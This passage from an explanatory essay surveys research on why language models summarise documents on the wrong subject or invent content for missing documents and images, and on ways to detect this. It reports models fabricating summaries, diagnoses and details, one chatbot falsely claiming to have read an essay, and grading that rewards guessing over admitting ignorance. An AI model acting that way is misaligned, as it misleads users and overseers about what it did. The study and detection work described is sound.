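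To see how a model might learn to do this, they tied templates to domains in training. They took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each type of fact its own template. In the template for countries, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The template for genre has an aside between dashes, followed by the claim that the work "evidently shares an established relationship with" its genre. They kept the wording vague because a word such as "located" would have revealed the domain. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples.

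The researchers separated meaning from template in two ways. They changed the words while keeping the template, and they put a fact from one domain into another domain's template, so that a place and its country appeared in the sentence pattern for genre. The table shows how often the largest instruction-tuned model, with 13 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Wording of the prompt | Template of the fact's own domain | Template of another domain |
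|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same template | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same template | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same template | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new template | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the wording came from training but the template came from another domain, even though the fact was the same. Using antonyms, which reverse the meaning of the sentence, made almost no difference as long as the template was the usual one. The two smaller models showed a similar pattern.

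The results with random words fit this account less well. A model relying only on the sequence of word classes should have kept answering correctly, but accuracy dropped to 0.13. This drop also seems inconsistent with the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example. The models apparently needed both the template and a reasonably normal sentence.

The large drop in the first row is also partly a product of the design. The wording was so vague that the template was the main indication in a training sentence of whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so a model that learned to use the template had learned a real pattern in its training data. The experiment shows that a model can treat sentence structure as a sign of domain, but it can't show how often the two are linked so closely in ordinary training text.

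Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using a public collection of training examples built from fixed templates. On a task of classifying tweets as positive or negative, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 with synonyms of "in-domain" templates and 0.48 with synonyms of "cross-domain" ones. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. For each item, the researchers counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym, so some of the drop would appear even if the model paid no special attention to syntax. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the collection. They also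 did not test reasoning models.

They also included a summarisation task, based on news articles, and scored each summary by the word pairs it shared with a reference summary. This score can fall because a summary gets the subject wrong or because it uses different words, so it cannot separate domain misattribution from ordinary variation. In a long document, one unusual template would probably have little effect among hundreds of sentences with different structures. The risk seems greater for a short text that imitates another kind of writing, such as the joke about Klay Thompson that was written like a victim's statement.

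### Changing a headline and keeping the article

The experiments on leakage, overshadowing and templates mostly don't give the model a document that could correct it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) changed only the headline of a news item and tested models with and without the article.

Researchers wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. One headline was neutral, and the others used a negative verb, emotional wording with a rough number, a positive angle or the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated how serious each event was on a scale of one to five. When the models saw only the headline, emotional wording raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points over the neutral version.

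Adding the article reduced the bias by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. If those reductions apply to the gaps for emotional headlines, about 0.16 to 0.35 points of bias remained. The researchers warn that their figures are simple averages without confidence intervals, and that ratings of the same event are not independent of each other.

A rating is also easier to sway than a judgment about the subject. An article may leave room for disagreement about how serious a flood was, so a dramatic headline can still push the rating up, but the article leaves little doubt that its subject is a flood. None of the headlines suggested a different event. The experiment supports the expectation that full text weakens a misleading cue, but it does not show what happens when the cue names the wrong field.

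### Changing the names in a program

Experiments on computer code come closer to that situation. Programmers give the parts of a program names such as `MinesweeperGame` or `check_won`, which help human readers much as a title and headings do. A researcher can replace many of these names consistently throughout the program without changing what it does.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced names in code with meaningless ones and asked models to summarise the code. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game and described how a player wins. With the meaningless names, it described line by line how the program updated a grid and never identified the game. On ordinary programs with descriptive names, replacing the names lowered GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes (large units of a program) from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's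 from 87.7 to 76.7.

On solutions to programming puzzles, where names are often single letters, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The structure of this code was enough to reveal its purpose. GPT-4o did the scoring, including for its own summaries, so small differences deserve little weight. But a gap of almost 29 points is hard to attribute to the scoring.

Le and colleagues' Minesweeper summary was uninformative, but it did not get the subject wrong. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) went further in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* by giving programs misleading names from an unrelated program. They showed models the renamed code with two descriptions, one of what the code did and one of the program that had supplied the names. The table shows how often each model chose the correct description.

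| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Names from another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did as well, or almost as well, when the names meant nothing (middle column), so they could choose correctly from the code alone. With misleading names, they chose the wrong program's description in roughly a quarter of cases because the names outweighed the evidence in the code.

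The effect was milder when the models wrote free-form summaries. Summaries of renamed code were more similar to the other program's description than expected by chance, but still closer to the original's. The models more often mixed in vocabulary from the wrong subject than switched to it completely. This is good evidence that a cue can mislead a model even when it has the full text, although all four models are old by 2026 standards.

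The danger is probably smaller for ordinary documents than for code. Much of the human language in a program is in its names, so replacing them changes the vocabulary throughout. Replacing a research paper's title changes one line and leaves the field's technical terms in the body.

In another test, Shen and colleagues asked models what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a list, using only programs in which nearby code was enough to determine the answer. Giving the variable a misleading name caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy. They attribute this to the evidence in the surrounding code. But they also changed only one name in this test and many in the others, which may partly explain why the results differed.

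An article with a misleading title partly resembles both tests. Only one line is wrong, but the rest of the article may not state the subject in any single line, so the model must infer it from the whole text. The librarian's clown experiment suggests that a bad title can be harmless when the body is present, but the clowns had no plausible connection with the rest of the paper. A title such as "Transformer failure under load" would be a harder test, because much of the body could seem to fit either meaning of "transformer".

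## Why a model answers when the document is missing

A chatbot given only a title or a link sometimes replies that it has not seen the document. Some researchers have found that recognising a familiar name can suppress a model's tendency to decline. Others argue that developers encourage guessing by comparing models on tests that give no credit for declining. Both groups mainly studied factual questions, so applying their work to summaries is an inference.

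### How a familiar name suppresses a refusal

A model represents each token in a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks such a list into a few components, called *features*, drawn from a very large set. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a sport or a city.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the researchers dropped the rest. They then gave every feature a score,

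$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown names on which the feature was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.8. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

A feature can accompany a refusal without causing it, so the researchers also changed the features. If *x* is the internal representation of a token and *d* is the direction that corresponds to a feature, they replaced *x* with

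$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

where α sets the strength of the change. They did this while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

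The researchers found these features in the base model, before any chat training. They suggest that chat training, which teaches a model to decline, reused a distinction the base model already made. Despite this distinction, the model's statements about itself were still unreliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced how features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked the resulting diagram by strengthening or weakening features in the model.

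In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. Given an unfinished sentence outside a chat, the model wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because such sentences usually end with a sport. Asked in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. According to the diagram, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any chat. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default and let the model reply "Basketball". Batkin's name does not activate them, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

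| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" strengthened | The model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" weakened | The model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" strengthened | The change was not enough to cause a refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" strengthened | The model invented an answer instead of declining |
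| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" weakened substantially | The model eventually declined instead of giving a wrong answer |

The last two rows come closest to a summary of an unseen document. Batson is one of the study's authors, and the unaltered model declined to name a paper of his. Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher, and the model credited him with a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model failed to decline because it recognised his name, even though it did not know the answer.

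The third row does not fit the diagram. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, which suggests to them that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their study is therefore good evidence that this mechanism exists in one model, but not that it accounts for most invented answers.

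### From a familiar name to a missing document

Neither team asked a model to summarise a document it did not have. If the mechanism also applies there, a well-known person or publication in a title could suppress a refusal, as Karpathy's name did. That would fit how ChatGPT invented an article about Taylor Swift from one of Willison's made-up addresses, but refused when a Google document's address contained only random characters. It would not explain why ChatGPT rejected the panda stories, which also named Swift.

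Familiarity with a subject is a sensible guide to whether a model can answer a factual question about it, since a model that knows a lot about Michael Jordan can probably name his sport. But it is a poor guide to whether a document is missing, because a model can know a lot about Taylor Swift whether or not a browsing tool has loaded a particular article about her. The model would need a separate signal of whether the text is in its context, and these experiments did not test for one.

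A researcher could test the connection by asking a model to summarize missing papers, half by famous authors and half by obscure ones, and measuring the "known answer" features each time. If famous names led to more invented summaries, weakening those features should restore the refusals.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why training leaves models with a tendency to guess. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The fourth, Vempala, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title.

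The first part of their argument concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements in this imagined test are valid and half are random errors, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of errors in the model's own writing then satisfies

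$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. The last two terms are small when there are many more ways to get a fact wrong than right and pretraining has gone well. A model that cannot sort statements about a subject will therefore write errors about it.

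"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example because a person's name gives no clue to the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of an article the model hasn't seen is similarly unpredictable. The title may reveal that the article is about a power outage, but not how many transformers failed.

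The second part concerns later training, which should teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers undermine this by optimising models for tests that award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. On average, guessing scores

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

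and abstaining scores 0, so the model does better by guessing. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing scores

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

and abstaining is better. To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, a test can set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an average score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

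which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% the paper gives 2 points, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model graded answers from 1 to 10, but they think even this grading may score "I don't know" below a partly made-up answer.

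None of the ten tests summaries of missing documents, so applying the paper's argument to them is again an inference. The paper comes closest when it remarks that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search tool finds no confident answer. The arithmetic suggests that such grading could strongly favor guessing. Suppose a grader gives one point for the right subject and none for admitting that the page is missing, and a descriptive web address leads the model to the right subject 90% of the time. A summary written without the page then averages 0.9 points. A one-point penalty for a wrong subject lowers the average only to 0.8, and the penalty has to exceed nine points before admitting that the page is missing scores better. A grader who compared the details with the article would give the same summary far fewer points.

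Kalai and colleagues also exclude errors that nobody can identify from the prompt and response alone, such as describing mobile phones to a user who asked about phones but meant landlines. A summary of a file that failed to upload is similarly hard to judge, because the evidence against it is in the missing file and not in the prompt.

### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because tests reward it. It argues that a model does not choose between answering and abstaining, because it can only generate text. This is a fair warning against picturing a model as a student who decides to bluff, but "I don't know" is generated text too, and Claude 3.5 Haiku produced something like it when asked about Batkin. The incentive argument requires only that training can make one kind of text more likely than another.

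A more serious weakness is that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but run no experiment to separate them, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. That paper compares questions about obscure but real cases with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest reply differs. A tester could usefully make the same comparison with documents by pairing links to obscure articles with links to articles that never existed.

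Benchmarks may not be the main source of the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another source. During training, people rate a model's answers and often prefer confident, fluent ones. A program trained to imitate their ratings learns this preference and passes it on to the model. A rater who didn't open the document could easily score an invented summary above an admission that the document was missing.

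*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents these explanations alongside a mathematical result from 2024, according to which every language model hallucinates on some inputs. If the result is correct, no change in grading can eliminate hallucination completely. But this general limit does not explain why a model fails to mention something as simple as a missing document.

Tangermann reports in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objected to the remedy, arguing that the AI industry has no economic incentive to fix hallucinations. This argument is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' explanation for guessing, and could help explain why companies might keep rewarding guessing.

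### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The most direct tests of a missing input use images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. They sent the questions without any pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They call a confident answer based on a non-existent image a *mirage*.

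On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, claims that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. That may be true of factual questions, but GPT-5 still wrote a full report on an X-ray that did not exist.

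The rates depend on GPT-5's judgment of whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The researchers counted every other response as a mirage, which could include a general answer that never claimed to describe a picture. The published examples are much clearer, and models often gave conflicting answers about the same missing image.

| Missing image | One answer | Another answer |
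|---|---|---|
| Tissue under a microscope | Kidney (GPT-5) | Heart muscle (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| An object in space | Mars (Gemini 3 Pro) | The Moon (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| A newspaper, to identify its language | Spanish (Gemini 3 Pro) | Chinese (Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning) |
| A handwritten note | A reminder to check the date on the milk (Gemini 3 Pro) | An apology for not being strong enough (Gemini 2.5 Pro with less reasoning) |

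In each case, the question indicated the general field and the model supplied the other details. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did much the same when they wrote two incompatible articles from the same web address.

The wording around a question also affected how often mirages occurred. They were less common in ordinary chat interfaces than through a programming interface. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" greatly increased the rates in the programming interface and brought those in the chat interfaces to a similar level. Summarising tools may have the same effect if they insert a heading such as "Document text" above an empty space. Asadi and colleagues did not test this, and they limit their conclusions to systems that process images or video along with text.

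They also removed the images from six established tests. Four models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. On a test of microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly without them, or 43.8%, compared with 61.5% with them. It therefore kept

$$\frac{43.8}{61.5} \approx 71\%$$

of its accuracy. Some of this is luck, since random choices among five options would be right 20% of the time. One of the other tests consists of yes-or-no questions, on which coin tosses would get half right.

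Luck cannot explain everything, though. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and answer options evidently contained many clues to the answers, just as a descriptive web address contains clues to an article's subject.

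When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. On the test covering 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and equally well in two. The researchers conclude that the model behaves differently when it treats the image as present, perhaps drawing on patterns it does not use when it is asked to guess. They say they have not identified the mechanism inside the model.

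### What training without missing inputs would teach

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a simpler explanation: the training examples never include a question whose image is missing or does not match, so the model gets no practice in noticing the problem. Ignoring images may also do little to hurt the model's accuracy in training, because many questions can be answered without them. Across the study's ten domains, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly with no image. The accuracy gain from adding images ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another.

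On this account, the model fills the gap with the images that its training data make likely for the question. In symbols,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{v} \hat{p}(v \mid \text{question}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid v, \text{question})$$

where *v* runs over possible images and $\hat{p}$ is how likely the training data make each one. People tend to publish images that show something noteworthy, so the imagined image is likely to show something noteworthy as well. That would explain a pattern that Asadi and colleagues found when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, 200 times for each of five types. It named diseases much more often than normal results, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

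If we replace images with documents, the formula describes a summary written from a title. The model would describe a typical document with that title, so the summary would be least accurate for an unusual document, such as an essay titled "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" that is about software rather than the film of that name. This is an analogy, since the study concerns images. Chat training may well include conversations in which a user forgot to attach a document, and those would teach a text model something that an image model never learned.

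A model can also ignore an image that is present, and readers cannot tell this from the answer alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image, labels the suspicious ones, and tests whether the model's internal representations predict the label. The same comparison would work for a model that has a paper's full text but may be writing from the title.

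*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) is a closer counterpart for text. This benchmark includes questions whose context the testers have withheld, along with questions about invented things, events after the model's training data end, and facts that are hard to find. It measures whether a model declines to answer and whether it invents an answer, and it compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. An earlier benchmark, SelfAware, addressed a different problem because it used questions that nobody could answer, whereas anyone who has the missing report can easily state its contents.

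Even questions with missing context differ somewhat from requests for summaries. A direct test could copy the design of Asadi and colleagues by asking for summaries of 200 absent documents from 20 domains, then recording how often the model responds that it has no document and how often its invented summaries match the real document's subject. Half the prompts could include a false statement that a document is attached, to test whether this has the same effect as it had with images.

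### Familiar subjects and unsupported content

Familiarity may also matter when the document is present. In 2024, Ramprasad and colleagues found more unsupported content in summaries of news than in summaries of bills or medical studies, and they suspected that familiarity played a part. The stronger model they tested was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and its successors may behave differently.

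Two linguists marked the errors for news, two attorneys for bills, and two doctors for medical studies. Errors on bills and medical studies typically came from misunderstanding a concept in the source. The researchers checked familiarity with the documents by asking for overviews from their titles and by searching a collection of training text for those titles. Both checks suggested greater familiarity with news, but the researchers still call their explanation speculative.

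Their figures also cast some doubt on the competing explanation, that copying kept the medical summaries accurate. The correlation between copying and accuracy was 0.61 for news, 0.38 for bills and only 0.16 for medical studies. If copying were the reason, we would expect a stronger correlation for medical studies. But the medical summaries contained so few errors that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

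A better test would use one type of document and vary only how much the model learned about the subject in training, for example with news reports about famous and obscure football clubs. News articles, bills and medical studies differ in too many other ways, including length and vocabulary.

Adding familiar facts to a news summary usually doesn't change its subject. But if the model had already misjudged the domain, the added facts would make the error worse. For example, a model that mistook a paper on electrical transformers for one on neural networks would have many familiar facts about neural networks to add. Ramprasad and colleagues did not report any such case.

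## How to detect a summary on the wrong subject

A summary written without the document can read as well as one written from it, so readers can rarely tell from the text whether the model had the source. They need other evidence, such as a record of what the model received, the document itself, or more summaries from the same model.

### What the tool fetched

When none of the document reached the model, the only direct evidence is the record of what the browsing tool fetched. A useful record lists the address the tool requested, the final address after any redirects, the server's status code, and the text passed to the model. A status code of 200 means that the server sent a page, 403 that it refused the request, and 404 that it found nothing at that address. A tool that tried to open Willison's invented address about Taylor Swift should have received a 404. For Patel's article, a tool that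 obeyed The Verge's robots.txt file would have recorded no successful request. In both cases, the software around the model could have stopped the summary before the model started writing.

A 200 is weaker evidence, because it means only that the server sent something. Nicholas's link led to a page in front of his essay, and servers often send such pages with a 200 too. A site with a paywall may also return a 200 with only a headline and one paragraph. The record therefore needs to include the text, or at least its length. If a 2,000-word article arrived as 60 words, the summary cannot be based on the article. The record also needs to include the text extracted from uploaded files. When GPT-5.2 wrote about dogs instead of a cat, the Word file had arrived, but a log of its extracted text would presumably have contained no comments.

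Most users never see such a record. At best, the chatbot displays a notice or a source label for each page it opened. Asking the chatbot whether it read the page is unreliable. ChatGPT, for example, told Nicholas it had read his essay when it had not. Authors who run their own websites can check their server's log. If no request arrived while the chatbot was answering, it did not open the live page, though it may have used a stored copy, as Bing's chatbot did.

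Even a complete record that the document arrived doesn't show what the model did with the text. Someone still has to compare the summary with the document.

### Checking each sentence

An entailment check makes this comparison one sentence at a time. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained small models to do it cheaply. The checker receives the document and one sentence of the summary and returns a score, and the sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. When there are several documents, support from any one of them is enough:

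$$\text{support}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

Here $M(D_j, c)$ is 1 if the checker finds that document $D_j$ supports sentence *c*, and 0 otherwise.

Sentences that combine facts from different parts of a document are the hardest to check. To train a checker on such cases, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences taken together. GPT-4 then wrote new versions that left out one of the two sentences. The checker could learn from pairs of similar documents, only one of which supported the claim.

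The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Random guessing would score 50%. On about 13,000 claims that people had labelled, their best model, a small one, scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Running the small model on the whole set cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

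Progress since then has been moderate. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared their product with the systems on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that grew out of that work. As of 15 November 2026, the best published system, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45% over eleven datasets. GauntletScore averaged 79.51%, a tie given its margin of error of about one point either way. On the ten datasets that Tang and colleagues used, nimble-v4-max averaged about 78%, only 3 points above GPT-4's 2024 result. On one of those ten, which pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, it scored 67.6%, below the small model's 69.9%.

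GauntletScore reached 76.5% on those news articles. It breaks a claim into parts, queries models from different companies about each part, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The figure is uncertain because the dataset contains just 57 unsupported summaries, of which GauntletScore caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson sell the product and keep its code closed, although they released its verdicts for others to score.

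These results may understate how well a checker would detect a wrong subject. Hobbs and Hinson describe the typical news summary in the benchmark as mostly right with one wrong detail. In a summary on the wrong subject, nearly every sentence should fail the check, so the software can count failures instead of flagging the summary at the first one.

Across the eleven datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Suppose it checks summaries of five sentences and its errors are independent of each other. An alarm at any failed sentence would go off for

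$$1 - 0.819^5 \approx 63\%$$

of entirely faithful summaries, which makes it useless. If the alarm requires at least three failures, its chance of going off is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

where *q* is the chance that a single sentence fails. For a summary entirely on the wrong subject, *q* is 0.772 and the alarm goes off 92% of the time. For a faithful one, *q* is 0.181 and the figure is about 4%.

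The checker's errors on different sentences are probably not independent, because a shared technical word could mislead it about several at once. A vague sentence such as "the paper examines failure under heavy load" also fits both kinds of transformer.

A checker's accuracy also depends on its training. In *FISCAL* (2025), a version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters classified 71.7% of financial claims correctly, and 86.7% after further training on such claims. Ramprasad and colleagues found that the scores of four older checkers had correlations with expert judgements of 0.45 to 0.59 for news, 0.15 to 0.30 for legal bills, and close to zero for medical studies. The medical result is hard to interpret because those summaries contained few errors, but the drop for bills is a reason not to assume that a checker that works on news will work in a specialised field.

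*LongNovel* (2026) points out that many detectors designed for short texts cannot take in a long document. The usual workaround is to cut the document into chunks and accept a sentence if any chunk supports it. This is reasonable for checking details, but it can hide a wrong subject. If a model summarises only the nursing foreword of the hospital finance report, every sentence passes, even when the checker has the complete report, because the foreword is one of its chunks. The check is designed to find sentences that the document does not support, not to test whether the summary covers the document's main subject.

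### Comparing domain labels

Software can address that gap by comparing the document's domain with the summary's. A classifier, which can be another language model, labels each one separately, and the software flags the summary if the labels differ. For the hospital report, the labels would be something like "health finance" and "history of medicine".

The classifier should not receive the document's title or address, since the cue that misled the summariser could also mislead the classifier. It should receive text from the whole document. If it received only the opening pages, it would label the hospital report as history, and the two labels would match despite the error.

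The list of domains determines what the method can catch. If the list has one entry for "engineering and computing", the method will miss a summary that turns electrical transformers into neural networks. With hundreds of narrow domains, a sound summary may get a neighbouring label and trigger a false alarm. The labels also have to be accurate. If the document's label and the summary's label are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time, and most of the remaining 19% of sound summaries would raise an alarm. To keep false alarms to about 5%, each label has to be right about 97.5% of the time.

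A tester could avoid some of this by having the classifier give probabilities for several domains and flagging only large differences. That would also help with a document that belongs to two domains, such as a paper on neural networks that predict faults in power stations.

Many serious errors leave the domain unchanged. The alert about Rafael Nadal was still about tennis, and Bednar's review was still about cybersecurity in healthcare. Catching these errors requires checking individual claims. A classifier that took "bricks" literally could also label hundreds of posts about Klay Thompson's missed shots as crime reports, and the comparison would then fail to flag Grok's story.

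### Changing the title and keeping the body

The methods so far check one summary, while a *swap test* checks the system that wrote it by changing a cue and leaving everything else the same. Shen and colleagues' experiment was a swap test on code. They put misleading names in computer programs, and models chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time.

For documents, a tester keeps the body fixed and has the model summarise it under several titles. With the invented paper on overloaded electrical transformers, the test could look like this:

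| Title above the same body | Subject if the model relies on the body | Subject if it relies on the title |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer failure under load (original) | Electrical engineering | Probably machine learning |
| Document 17 (neutral) | Electrical engineering | Unclear |
| Overheating in oil-filled power transformers (accurate) | Electrical engineering | Electrical engineering |
| Slow responses in large neural networks (misleading) | Electrical engineering | Machine learning |

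The neutral title shows whether any change of title affects the output. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit with a similar control. The audit tested whether information about a user, stored in an AI agent's memory, changed which news outlets the agent cited. Besides memories about political identity or favourite outlets, it included one about houseplants. Across six models, the houseplant memory produced no detectable change in any of five outcomes, while several of the political and media memories had an effect even when compared with it. This supports the conclusion that the content of those memories mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

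A model's output varies from run to run, so a tester needs many summaries under each title. Ten correct ones out of ten may look convincing, but a system that fails 26% of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 attempts, since

$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 correct summaries in a row.

In the reverse swap, the tester keeps the title and replaces the body with that of a paper from another field. If the summary hardly changes, the model is writing from the title. For links, the tester can change a working address so that it leads nowhere, as Willison proposed.

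A swap test requires control over the model's input, which the user of a news feed or a phone does not have. It also covers only the cues the tester thought to change, so a test that swaps only titles would miss a system's misreading of a slang word in the body. Some influence from a title is legitimate, because the title is part of the document and can settle a question the body leaves open. A change of subject counts as a failure only when it contradicts the body.

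### Sampling several answers

Another approach needs no source document. If a model is guessing, its guesses may differ, so software can ask the same question several times and measure the disagreement. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this for meaning instead of wording. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations in 2024. The software samples, say, ten answers and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

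$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose ten one-sentence answers to "What is this paper about?" divide into six on neural networks and four on electrical equipment. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. A user who sets the warning threshold at 0.5 would catch the disagreement about the transformer paper.

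If all ten answers are about neural networks, the entropy is

$$H = -1 \times \ln 1 = 0$$

and the summary passes, although every answer is wrong. The method measures whether a model is consistent, and a strong cue makes it consistently wrong. In the earlier calculation, the title alone gave odds of 9 to 1 for machine learning. A model that picked its subject in those proportions would choose machine learning in all ten samples with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. At odds of 99 to 1 the figure is about 90%. The more misleading the title, the safer the summary appears. A swap test can expose such a case, because the ten answers should change when a neutral title replaces the misleading one.

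When a model doesn't have the document's text, sampling several answers may work better for checking details than for checking the subject. ChatGPT and GPT-4 agreed on the subject of Willison's imaginary article but invented incompatible details. Those were two different models, but repeated answers from a single model could differ in the same way. A user can test this by pasting a link into several new chats and comparing names and numbers. Agreement isn't proof, since a model can repeat the same likely guess. Short questions with definite answers give clearer results than whole summaries, which seldom mean exactly the same thing even when all of them are faithful.

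The methods also differ in cost and in the access they need to the model. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU* (2026) notes that sampling works on a model whose internals are hidden but multiplies the cost of each answer. It places Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 work among methods that need token probabilities or internal activations, which many commercial models do not reveal. The simpler calculation above only counts answers, so it needs neither. *OpenHalDet* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing 16 detectors on 17 datasets according to the access they require.

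### What the benchmarks count

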